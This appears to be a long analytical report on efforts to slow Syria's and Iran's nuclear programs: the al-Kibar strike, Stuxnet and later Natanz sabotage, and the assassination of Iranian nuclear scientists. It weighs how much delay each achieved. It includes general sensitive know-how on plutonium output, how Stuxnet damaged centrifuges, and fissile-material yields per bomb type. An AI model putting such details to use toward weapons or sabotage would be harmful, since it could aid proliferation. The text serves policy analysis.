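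Syria may also have planned to have the plutonium separated abroad. In 2008 an adviser to Israel's National Security Council told The Guardian that Iran was to receive some of it, a claim the Bush administration did not endorse. The evidence of planned reprocessing in Syria now makes it more likely that the Syrians intended to separate the plutonium themselves, perhaps with North Korean help. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria’s Proliferation Past* lists such help as an open question, along with any assistance in enriching uranium or designing a weapon.

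Other open questions may still be answered. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two further locations they visited in August 2026, but Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reports that they were still waiting for environmental sample results. In its statement to the board, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), the British government asks where the uranium came from. Syria had a pilot plant near Homs for extracting uranium from phosphoric acid, built with IAEA help in the 1980s, but no public evidence connects the plant to the fuel rods.

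### Why Syria did not rebuild

The civil war is enough to explain why Syria built no reactor after 2011. Assad lost much of Deir ez-Zor, and the Islamic State held al-Kibar until a US-backed Syrian force captured it in March 2017. But the war began three and a half years after the strike, and nobody has reported that Syria was building a second reactor in that time. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes the research and storage sites that survived the bombing as mostly inactive.

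The most likely reason for the inactivity is that Syria had lost a reactor it could not build by itself. Its largest declared reactor was a Chinese research reactor that produced 30 kilowatts of heat. If al-Kibar matched the roughly 25 megawatts of the North Korean reactor it was modeled on, it was about 800 times as powerful. Suleiman's secrecy made the shortage of specialists worse, because people who knew only their own task could not easily have rebuilt the whole project. Unlike Iraq, which had thousands of staff and used suppliers in several countries, Syria depended on one supplier for the reactor and most of the expertise.

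The 2026 discoveries complicate this picture. Al Majalla takes the fuel plant as a sign that Syria was developing its own capability, and making tonnes of uranium metal into fuel rods takes some industrial skill, though Syria may have depended on North Korean equipment and advisers for this too. The uranium also shows how badly the loss of the reactor hurt the program. Yadlin says Israel concentrated on the main building because any uranium in Syria would lose its value once the reactor was gone. If the rods already existed in 2007, the raid left a fuel plant and tens of tonnes of fuel untouched, but apparently neither was of any use to Syria.

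Without a reactor, Syria would have needed an entire enrichment industry to make a weapon from natural uranium. An attacker could not count on this obstacle if the surviving stockpile were already enriched, like the French fuel that Iraq tried to turn into a bomb.

Exposing North Korea as the supplier should have made a second sale harder. But US officials said in April 2008 that they had information that North Korea kept helping Syria after the raid. They did not specify the kind of help, and it may have been only with clearing the site. Their statement is still a reason not to give exposure much of the credit.

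IAEA scrutiny probably did less to keep Syria from rebuilding than the threat of another raid. Syria defied the agency from 2008 onward with few consequences, and inspectors did not find the fuel until a new government led them to it. But a new reactor would have been much harder to hide than boxes of uranium, and after 2007 several intelligence services were looking for one. Assad also knew that Israel had read the project's files and had promised to bomb any replacement.

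On 1 August 2008 an Israeli sniper shot Suleiman dead at a resort on the Syrian coast. He had known more than anyone else about how the parts of the project fit together, and it is still unclear who took charge of the nuclear material after his death. But Syria had shown no public sign of rebuilding in the eleven months before he died, so his killing was probably not the main reason it stopped.

None of this shows that Assad stopped wanting a bomb. He kept the uranium for seventeen years, perhaps because he hoped to use it one day. He might equally have kept it because declaring or exporting it would have proved that he had lied to the IAEA.

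### What Syria might have had by 2011

If Israel had not bombed the reactor, the amount of plutonium in its fuel by March 2011, when the uprising against Assad began, would have depended on when the reactor started and how well it ran. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. The table assumes an output of 25 megawatts and 5 to 8 kilograms of plutonium per bomb. The lower figure is the one used in the Osirak estimates, and the higher is the IAEA's yardstick for a first weapon.

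| Start of operation | Share of the time running | Plutonium by March 2011 | Bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 80% | 24 kg | 3 to 4 |
| End of 2008 | 50% | 10 kg | 1 to 2 |
| End of 2009 | 50% | 6 kg | 0 to 1 |

The first row assumes that the Israeli estimate of the start-up date was right and that the reactor would have run smoothly from the beginning. A first reactor in a country with so little experience would more likely have had delays and breakdowns, as in the other two rows. The fuel supply was probably not an obstacle. Yongbyon's reactor holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so the 55 tonnes of rods would have made a full first load if they were ready in time.

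All this plutonium would still have been inside spent fuel, and nobody has found a plant where Syria could have separated it. Syria would also have needed a working implosion design, which Iraq still lacked in 1991. So Syria in 2011 would probably have had plutonium but no bomb. To finish a weapon by then, it would have needed a hidden separation plant, or foreign help with both the plutonium and the design. It is well established that the reactor was nearly complete, but these further steps are guesswork.

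What the war would have done to a running reactor is also guesswork. Assad might have defended the site more fiercely, or shut the reactor down and moved the fuel west. If he had done neither, the Islamic State would have captured at least several tonnes of spent fuel. It would have had great difficulty making a weapon from the fuel, but it could have spread dangerous radioactive material. An Assad government with even one bomb might have deterred the foreign powers that later intervened against it.

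### Whether the strike ended the program

Without the civil war, Syria could have built a second reactor. The first took roughly six years to build, so a replacement begun at once with North Korean help would have been ready in about 2013. If the plutonium separation plant was two years behind the reactor in 2007, the program would have had to wait those two years anyway, and losing the reactor would have delayed it by about four years, provided Syria did not speed up the work. If the plant was not behind, the delay would have been about six years. These estimates assume that Syria started rebuilding immediately, and there is no public sign that it did.

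The strike therefore delayed Syria's program by at least several years, and this delay is far more certain than any from the raid on Osirak. Al-Kibar was better suited to making plutonium than Osirak, was closer to operation and had no inspectors, and there is no evidence that bombing it led Syria to start a larger effort. But the Syrian government still had its uranium, and perhaps its supplier, so it could have tried again. The civil war took away that chance, and the program came to a verifiable end only after Assad fell and his successors placed the uranium under IAEA supervision.

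How much the strike did to end Syria's nuclear program depends partly on when Syria made the fuel rods, which the IAEA's September 2026 report did not establish. If Syria finished them before the strike, the program may well have ended when the reactor was destroyed. If Syria was still making them after it lost the reactor, the strike probably only delayed the program and the war stopped it.

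## Stuxnet and later sabotage at Natanz

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz was a harder target than al-Kibar. Syria's program depended on one building, while Natanz held thousands of small centrifuges that Iran made itself, and losing some did not make the others useless. From about 2007, attackers tried to wear the plant down with Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges through the computers controlling them. Explosions hit Natanz in 2020 and 2021. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and the explosions to Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged its part.

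### How Stuxnet worked, and why it worked slowly

The control computers at Natanz had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, think Stuxnet reached them on a removable drive, which staff may have carried in without knowing it was infected. Stuxnet took over the devices that set the centrifuges' speed. For short periods it drove the rotors faster than they could safely spin, or slowed them sharply, and then did nothing for weeks. Excessive speed or vibration can break a rotor, and the shock can destroy neighboring centrifuges. Operators saw normal readings throughout, and the alarms did not sound.

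This was the second version of the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that Albright founded, reports in *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) that an earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, when Iran was still setting up its first large group of centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial machinery, analyzes both versions in *To kill a centrifuge* (2013). The earlier version was much more complex and strained the rotors by raising the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It attacked only a third of the machines in the group. The institute doesn't know why, but notes that this could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

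Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was unreliable enough to hide sabotage. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that up to ten percent failed each year in normal use. In a plant with 8,700 centrifuges that is up to 870 a year, so Iranian engineers could easily blame some extra breakages on bad parts or poor assembly. If the damage looked accidental, the attackers could go on causing it. After an explosion, the engineers would have known they were under attack. They would have searched the computers, tightened security and replaced what they had lost, and their government might have retaliated.

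The confusion also helped the attackers. David Sanger of the New York Times, citing unnamed officials in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), wrote that the Iranians would shut down a whole group of 164 centrifuges when a few failed, and that they fired people. Time spent looking for faults in working machines added to the delay without breaking anything.

But secrecy also limited the damage. Because the breakages had to look like ordinary failures, they could not greatly exceed the normal failure rate for long, and Iran kept installing new centrifuges in the meantime.

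### The evidence for 1,000 broken centrifuges

IAEA inspectors visited Natanz regularly and counted the centrifuges. Iran arranged them in linked groups of 164, called cascades, with 18 cascades to a module. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that 3,936 centrifuges were enriching uranium on 2 November 2009 and another 4,756 were installed but not enriching, for a total of 8,692. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) reports that by the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected centrifuges in 11 of the second module's 18 cascades, emptied one cascade in the third module, and begun emptying another.

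Albright and colleagues inferred that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken in about three months, more than would normally break in a year, and that Iran had replaced them. The IAEA reported only that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges", without saying how many had broken or why. The number of installed centrifuges fell by only 82, to 8,610, because Iran kept adding and replacing machines.

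Several facts point to Stuxnet as the cause. It infected far more computers in Iran than anywhere else, and the normal running speed written into its code matches the IR-1's. In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said Westerners had sent a virus "one year and several months ago", which fits the timing, although he claimed Iran had caught it before it did any harm.

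Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the devices Stuxnet was written to attack, and the first module ran almost undisturbed through the same months. A batch of faulty parts might explain the breakages in the second module, but those centrifuges had run well in the first half of 2009, and bad parts would probably have failed sooner. Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" but do not claim it is proven. It probably caused a large part of the damage, though the figure of 1,000 centrifuges could be off by several hundred either way.

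### Iran's uranium output before, during and after

The table shows Iran's production of low-enriched uranium at Natanz, in kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. The last row comes from BASIC's *Latest IAEA assessment of Iran's nuclear program echoes recent Agency reports*, and the rest come from IAEA reports, including one reprinted in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2010). Some of the figures are Iran's own estimates, which the IAEA checked later. Each centrifuge count is for a single day in or close to the period.

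| Period | Centrifuges enriching | Output | Output per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2008 to 30 Oct 2009 | 3,936 to 4,920 | 924 kg | 81 kg |
| 23 Nov 2009 to 29 Jan 2010 | 3,772 | 257 kg | 115 kg |
| 30 Jan to 17 Oct 2010 | 3,772 to 3,936 | 1,070 kg | 125 kg |
| 18 Oct 2010 to 5 Feb 2011 | 4,816 to 5,184 | 471 kg | 129 kg |

Output of enriched uranium rose by about 40 percent during the months when the centrifuges were failing. One reason it did not fall is that the 11 damaged cascades had mostly been idle. In early November, 12 cascades in the second module were spinning without uranium, and the six that were producing kept doing so. The trouble seems to have begun earlier, since the number of cascades producing in that module had dropped from 12 in June 2009 to ten in August and six in November. Across the whole plant, the number of centrifuges enriching uranium had peaked at 4,920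 in June, according to Albright and Shire (2009), *IAEA Report on Iran*.

Iran made up for its broken centrifuges by getting more out of each one that still worked, at least 50% more than in 2009. Nobody outside Iran has explained how. The plant still performed far below what its designers had intended, and after February 2010 it used more raw uranium for each kilogram of product, so the surviving centrifuges may not have been working properly either. On 16 November 2010 enrichment had stopped altogether, but within a week 28 cascades were running again. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) speculated in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may also have stopped the plant to remove the malware from its computers.

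The policy analyst Greg Jones concluded that Iran's uranium enrichment had not slowed. He calculated in *What Cyber Attack?* (2011) that Iran was making low-enriched uranium 60 percent faster in early 2011 than in 2009, the year the cyberattacks had supposedly slowed production.

### How much time Stuxnet gained

US officials thought Stuxnet had considerably delayed Iran's nuclear program. The K1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran's nuclear program* gives the government's internal estimate of the delay as at least a year and a half, and the officials Sanger cites put it at eighteen months to two years. The security company Kaspersky Lab put it as high as five years or more. None of these estimates came with a published calculation.

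Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, doubts claims that Stuxnet did much damage. The publisher's summary of her article *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) describes the evidence of damage as circumstantial and inconclusive, and the 2009 version of Stuxnet as neither very effective nor well-timed. She relies on the IAEA's physical inventories, which show that the plant performed better every year. In a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she concedes that growth might have been faster without the attack, but says "it is evident that there was no setback during that period."

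That concession matters more than she suggests, because a growing program can be delayed even while its output rises. Iran was installing centrifuges quickly in 2009, but most of the new ones did not go into production that year or the next.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much production Iran could have lost. From late November 2009 to mid-October 2010, Iran produced 1,327 kilograms, or about 0.031 kilograms a month for each working centrifuge. The estimate assumes that more centrifuges could have worked equally well over those months. The last column shows how long Iran would have needed to make up the shortfall at its later rate of about 130 kilograms a month.

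| Centrifuges enriching without Stuxnet | Output | Shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,920 (the level of June 2009) | 1,650 kg | 320 kg | 2 to 3 months |
| 5,904 (the first two modules in full) | 1,980 kg | 650 kg | 5 months |
| 8,692 (every centrifuge installed in November 2009) | 2,910 kg | 1,580 kg | 12 months |

Even the last row falls short of the officials' eighteen months, and it assumes that Iran would have run its entire third module, which had not enriched anything before the breakages. The middle row is more plausible. The calculation leaves out any effect Stuxnet had on the machines that kept running, and everything it did before November 2009. That earlier damage is nearly impossible to measure because the plant opened in February 2007 and the first version of Stuxnet was apparently active by the end of that year, so there is little undisturbed operation to compare with.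 Officials with access to intelligence may have known of losses that the IAEA's figures do not show. On the public evidence, a delay of a few months to a year in Iran's supply of low-enriched uranium is more likely than either no delay or two years. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, similarly concludes that Stuxnet at best caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself."

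A delay in the uranium supply need not have delayed a bomb, because Iran was hedging and had no known date by which it meant to have a weapon. While the attackers were wearing down the main plant, Iran took a more important step at a small pilot plant at Natanz. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium there to nearly 20 percent, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It started with a single cascade of 164 centrifuges and moved some 1,950 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, nearly everything it had produced, to the pilot plant's feed station. A year later Jones calculated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in 65 days, using its stocks and working centrifuges.

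Barzashka goes further and argues that Stuxnet helped Iran on balance, if its government wanted a bomb, because Iran became more careful about protecting its plants and the rest of the world believed that the program was crippled and left it to progress quietly. The first reason is plausible, but the second is hard to reconcile with the sanctions of those years. The Security Council imposed a new round in June 2010, and Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012.

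### What the attack cost

Stuxnet's developers had to know which control equipment Natanz used and how its centrifuges would react. Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA lacked this information because Iran had never let inspectors look closely enough at the equipment. Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that such attacks are complex enough to be mainly within reach of powerful states, and that they add only a little to the power those states already have. Other saboteurs had tampered with power supplies that Iran bought in Turkey for the pilot plant, which was simpler but reportedly did only limited damage.

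In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, found that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. But she also estimated that the benefits each side saw in the contest were about a hundred times its costs, so the expense probably did not matter much to either. Governments considering a war over the same centrifuges could have thought even a few months' delay was worth the money.

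Discovery hurt the attackers more than the expense did. The later version spread well beyond Natanz, and security companies found it in 2010. After that, Iran knew what to look for, and anyone could study the code. Langner suggests that between 2008 and 2009 the attackers realized they were running the first field experiment with a new kind of weapon and became less careful about secrecy. This is speculation, and impatience would explain the change just as well. If the earlier, more careful version was breaking too few centrifuges, a cruder one that spread more easily may have seemed worth the risk of exposure.

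Langner also believes that a small team could now build a similar weapon for much less, and Albright and colleagues worried that a hostile state might use a modified version against American power grids. The published code would save such a team some work, but they would still have to learn how a different plant was laid out, and learning that about Natanz was a large part of what made Stuxnet difficult.

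### The explosions of July 2020 and April 2021

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran broke the agreement's limits one after another.

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked much of a new building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, which enrich several times as fast as the IR-1. Iranian officials admitted that the damage was significant and would slow production of the centrifuges. An assembly hall is in some ways a better target than the centrifuges themselves, because losing the hall also makes it harder to replace centrifuges that break later. But Iran was able to build another hall, and in September it announced that the replacement would be inside the mountains near Natanz, where saboteurs and bombs would have more trouble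 reaching it.

The second explosion, on 11 April 2021, cut the power to the enrichment halls. Iran first denied any harm to the plant and later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Albright believes the attackers meant to damage the centrifuges. A plant can restore its electricity quickly, but centrifuges have to slow down gradually, and some will break if the main and backup power suddenly fail. Accounts of the damage conflicted, and there is no reliable public count of the centrifuges lost.

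Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and it began within the week. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to Israeli sabotage. Uranium at 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. As in 2010, Iran needed only a small number of centrifuges in the pilot plant for this, and the attack on the main halls did not prevent it.

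Iran might have gone to 60 percent without the explosion, because it had been escalating for months. After its leading nuclear weapons scientist was killed in November 2020, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent, which resumed in January. In February, Iran stopped applying the extra inspection measures it had accepted under the 2015 agreement (IAEA, 2021). But the law did not require 60 percent, and Iran immediately and publicly tied that decision to the explosion. The sabotage very likely made Iran take the step sooner, and perhaps gave it a pretext it would otherwise have lacked.

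### Time for diplomacy, or a reason to escalate

Before the explosions, it was reasonable to hope that sabotage would give negotiators time, but Stuxnet's delay had ended long before the interim agreement of November 2013. Albright and his colleague Andrea Stricker had made the case for that hope in January 2011 in USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, whose subtitle calls the setbacks "a key for U.S. diplomacy". They estimated that some 2,000 centrifuges had broken at Natanz since 2007, from all causes. The Cato Institute puts Iran's low-enriched uranium at 839 kilograms in 2008 and 8,271 in 2013, so Iran negotiated with a far larger program than the one Stuxnet had attacked. The sanctions and Rouhani's election in June 2013 explain the agreement's timing better than the sabotage does.

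Stuxnet may also have helped diplomacy by keeping Israel from bombing Iran. Sanger reported that one of Washington's aims was to persuade Israel that the program could be slowed without bombing. If Israel held back for that reason, the operation gained years in which an agreement was still possible, even if it broke few centrifuges. Nobody knows whether Israel would otherwise have attacked, but this is a better argument for Stuxnet than the uranium figures.

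The 2021 sabotage made the negotiators' work harder. Talks on restoring the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna on 6 April, five days before the explosion. They continued afterwards, but Iran now had a new activity to bargain with and was gaining experience that no agreement could undo. The talks failed in 2022, for many reasons besides this one.

Secrecy may account for part of the difference. While Stuxnet remained hidden, Iran's leaders had nothing to avenge and no public humiliation to answer, whereas the 2021 explosion was on the news within hours. After Stuxnet became known, US officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which some analysts read as retaliation. The effect of any single attack is hard to isolate in such a long exchange. In a later talk at the Hertie School, Lindsay argued that Stuxnet is better understood as part of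 two decades of covert campaigns than as a separate act of war.

The attacks at Natanz slowed Iran's production of centrifuges and low-enriched uranium, both of which it could replace. At least one attack also hastened Iran's move to higher enrichment, which shortened its path to a bomb. Iran began building a stock of this more highly enriched uranium in the week after the 2021 explosion and held 440 kilograms of it before the strikes of June 2025.

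## The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

Iran could replace the centrifuges it lost at Natanz, but experienced bomb designers take much longer to replace, and in January 2010 somebody began killing them. States had targeted nuclear scientists since the 1940s. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists at Georgia Tech, have gathered data on nearly 100 instances between 1944 and 2025. One of the better-known killings, that of Yahya el-Meshad in Paris in 1980, did not stop Iraq's reactor project.

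### Whom the attackers killed

Most of the victims had worked on weapons rather than enrichment. In the early 2000s, the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led the Amad Plan, Iran's secret program to design a nuclear bomb. According to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that Iran halted its warhead work in 2003, while Israel claims that Iran secretly preserved key parts of it. Many Amad veterans later worked for SPND, a military research organization that Fakhrizadeh also led.

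| Date | Victim | Role | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Physicist, a leader of the Amad Plan | Iran blamed Israel and the US |
| 29 November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, a leader of the Amad Plan | Iran blamed Israel and the US |
| 23 July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer, reportedly worked on switches for detonators | Iran blamed Israel and the US |
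| 11 January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Chemical engineer, procurement official at Natanz | Iran blamed Israel and the US |
| 27 November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of the Amad Plan, later of SPND | Iran blamed Israel |
| June 2025 | At least 14 people | Mostly weapons specialists and professors | Israel claimed the killings |
| 28 February 2026 | Hossein Jabal Amelian and Reza Mozaffari-Nia | Head and former head of SPND | Israel claimed the killings |
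| 28 March 2026 | Ali Fouladvand | Head of research at SPND | Airstrike in the US-Israeli war |

Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, another Amad leader, survived a bomb on the day Shahriari died. He ran Iran's Atomic Energy Organization from 2011 to 2013, and Israel killed him in June 2025. *IDF TVRDI* (Radić, 2026) relays the Israeli military's claim about the two SPND chiefs. Fouladvand had also survived an attack in June 2025 that killed his wife, according to Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026).

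Counts of the scientists killed differ. The figure of at least 14 for June 2025 comes from Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* lists 19, but only 11 appear on the Israeli military's list. The institute found no evidence tying the other eight to the weapons program. One was a victim's wife, and another may have died only because a building near his home exploded. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, quoted in Haqqin.az's *Нетаньяху*, claimed that Israel killed 12 scientists in June 2025 and eight more in the 2026 war. It is unclear whether his 2026 count includes the three SPND officials in the table.

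### What a program loses with its experts

The best argument for attacking people instead of buildings comes from *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995). MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude from the history of weapons programs and the recollections of designers that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge, which people hold but cannot fully write down. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a state that later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of it rather than copy it.

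The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the atomic bomb to be simple to design. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

The Soviet bomb program is a partial test of how far documents can replace people. Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its copy until 1949. It also had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium in those years, so a lack of skill explains at most part of the delay.

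The eleven people on Israel's list had the kind of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. Six were experts in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once, four specialized in the device that supplies the first neutrons, and four specialized in the measurements used to test components. At least three could simulate a nuclear explosion on a computer. Six had been senior managers at SPND. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that in such a secretive program, only a few people may have known how all the parts were meant to work together.

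Iran's weapons scientists had seen this danger. At meetings in 2003 about scaling down and hiding the Amad Plan, Alimohammadi urged his colleagues to document all their work and keep their best staff. Israel also stole much of the Amad archive from Tehran in 2018 and, according to the institute, destroyed a copy in June 2025. A new team would therefore have fewer experienced people to ask and perhaps fewer records to consult.

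But the eleven had already had decades to pass on what they knew. Their average age was 60, so Iran would soon have had to replace several of them anyway. Ten had held university posts, and the institute describes the universities as a pool from which the secret program could recruit. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is about a country with no new generation of designers, and killing a few dozen people does not create that situation if their students and deputies survive.

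Killing scientists could also slow a program by frightening those who remain. During the June 2025 war, Israel warned Iranian scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. Zarka said future recruits would "think twice". Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted by Fox News, also thinks successors may fear for their lives, but he expects Iran to find replacements and says the full effect is unclear.

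Protecting the surviving scientists takes effort and can itself harm the nuclear program. Dnevni avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije* cites a Telegraph report that Iran moved most of them into safe houses and gave their teaching to people outside the program. This makes them harder to kill, but they can no longer train students in the ordinary way. Iran also hanged one of its nuclear scientists, Ruzbeh Vadi, whom it accused of passing Israel information used to kill his colleagues. In the same report, Israeli experts say that every key Iranian scientist has at least one deputy and works in a group of two or three, so that the work can continue after an assassination.

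### Whether Iran slowed down

Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium rose almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, despite the first four killings. Parliament responded to Fakhrizadeh's death by ordering higher enrichment, so his death probably hastened the move to 60 percent enrichment in 2021.

Enrichment is a poor measure of what the killings achieved. Of the five victims from 2010 to 2020, only Ahmadi Roshan worked at an enrichment plant. The others mattered mainly for building a weapon. If US intelligence is right that Iran stopped designing warheads in 2003, their deaths could delay a bomb only if Iran later decided to build one, and by then it might have trained replacements.

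William Tobey, a former US nonproliferation official, judged the advantages of killing scientists "modest at best". He wrote that the attacks might delay a program but would not halt it (Tobey 2012). When his article reappeared after Fakhrizadeh's death, an editor's note cited a Washington Post report that the killing would have little effect on Iran's current program (Tobey 2020). Even the Institute for Science and International Security, which is much more favorable to the later campaign, considers the losses before 2025 manageable for Iran in the long term.

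Opinions differ more on the June 2025 killings. Zarka said losing the whole group had set Iran back by "quite a number of years". Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US diplomat, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down" who would get the job done eventually. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, considered fissile material the key element and the rest reasonably well known. In *Significant achievements*, Citrinowicz (2026), a former Israeli intelligence officer, argues that the whole campaign set Iran back several years, but that losing particular people does not erase decades of know-how.

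Israel's later statements support the skeptics. On 3 March 2026 its military said it had struck Min Zadai, a partly underground site where nuclear scientists were allegedly developing key weapon components. The Jerusalem Post reports that the site may have been central to Iran's attempts to recover its weapons capabilities after June 2025. If so, Iran had found people to resume the work within nine months of losing its most senior experts. But the Israeli military had just bombed the site, so it had an interest in describing the work there as important, and nobody has shown how good the new team was.

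### The German rocket engineers in Egypt

Israel had a better chance of depriving a program of its experts in 1962, when Egypt publicly launched rockets designed by West German engineers. There were few leading specialists, and Egypt had hardly anyone who could replace them. Heinz Krug, whose Munich company supplied the project, disappeared that September. Ronen Bergman writes that Mossad abducted and killed him. In November a letter bomb maimed the secretary of Wolfgang Pilz, one of the chief engineers, and a parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. In February 1963 a gunman shot at Hans Kleinwächter, who was working on guidance, and missed.

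The campaign broke down in March, when Swiss police arrested two Israeli agents who had threatened an engineer's daughter. When Mossad's director resigned, most of the engineers were still working for Egypt. They left over the next few years, many for jobs that West Germany arranged for them at home. Egypt never developed a reliable guidance system. The violence alone had not driven the engineers out, though fear may have made those jobs more attractive.

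This method would be hard to repeat in Iran. The German engineers had other employers and a safe country to return to. Iranian weapons specialists live in their own country, under a government that could stop them from leaving. Most of the eleven on Israel's list earned their doctorates in Iran, so the country can train replacements.

### Legal and moral objections

Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill someone only to stop an imminent threat to life. It is very doubtful that an engineer driving to work poses such a threat, so the killings from 2010 to 2020 are the hardest to defend. The rules are looser in war, when a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces and civilians who directly take part in hostilities, but it still may not deliberately attack other civilians.

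Outsiders mostly lack the facts needed to tell whether a weapons scientist falls into either group. For this reason, Laurie Blank, a specialist in humanitarian law quoted by Arab News, said it was too early to judge the June 2025 killings. Zarka argued that the victims were killed for making a weapon, not for knowing physics. But the IAEA's director said that month that his agency "did not have proof" of a systematic Iranian effort to build one, according to the Arms Control Association.

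Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considers the scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a government that calls for Israel's elimination. He adds that Germany and Japan would not have hesitated to kill the Manhattan Project's scientists. That is probably true, but it shows how easily any government could justify killing its enemy's weapons scientists, including Israeli scientists.

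Podvig asked where such a campaign would stop, and whether physics students would be next. During the 2026 war, a source told CNN, in a report carried by KION, that the targets included scientists and "the ranks that could replace them". An attacker would have to do something like this to remove tacit knowledge permanently, so the campaign becomes harder to justify as it becomes more thorough. It also kills people who had no part in the work, such as the 17-year-old son of the explosives expert Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber. Israel killed the father eleven days after the son.

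Some defenders reply that a few killings are better than a war or a nuclear attack. This would be a strong argument if the killings had prevented either, but Israel went to war with Iran anyway. The policy analyst Kelsey Davenport, quoted by WWBL, also warns that scientists may sell their expertise to other states or groups that want nuclear weapons.

### How much delay

No one has separated the effect of the killings from that of other measures. The assassinations of 2010 to 2012 coincided with sabotage and new sanctions, and in June 2025 Israel killed scientists and bombed nuclear sites in the same twelve days. Comparing countries does not help much either, because governments tend to kill scientists when, as Tobey argues, they see no other option.

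US intelligence estimates give a rough upper limit on how far the killings of June 2025 set back an Iranian bomb. According to Reuters, US intelligence estimated before the war that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterwards in nine months to a year. By these estimates, the bombing and the killings together set Iran back about six months, so the killings alone set it back no more than that. The estimate had not changed by May 2026, although Israel had killed more scientists by then. American analysts may have thought the loss of the scientists mattered little, or that another step, such as enriching the uranium, would hold Iran up for longer.

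David Albright's institute is far more optimistic about the damage. Its May 2026 report, described in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), rates Iran's chances of completing a weapon as low even over one to two years, because Iran has lost sites, equipment and people. The two sides may disagree partly because they are estimating different things. The American figure is a length of time, while the institute also considers whether the bomb would work. Albright told Reuters that the killings had made a working bomb much less certain.

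Iran could make up for some of the lost expertise by building a simpler gun-type bomb, because much of that expertise concerned implosion, which a gun-type bomb does not need. By Holdren's figures, Iran's 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium would yield about 284 kilograms at 93 percent, enough for five gun-type bombs or 11 to 14 implosion bombs. A gun-type bomb is heavy and hard to fit on a missile, but Abbasi-Davani claimed on Iranian television shortly before his death that Iran needed neither a missile nor an airplane to deliver one.

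The killings before 2025 probably did not delay an Iranian bomb much, since Iran does not seem to have been building one. The killings in 2025 and 2026 might add some months to a future attempt, and perhaps more than a year if Iran insists on an implosion warhead for its missiles. The delay would be shorter if Iran settled for a cruder weapon, or if the deputies already knew most of what the dead scientists knew.

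## The bombing of Iran's enrichment plants in 2025 and 2026

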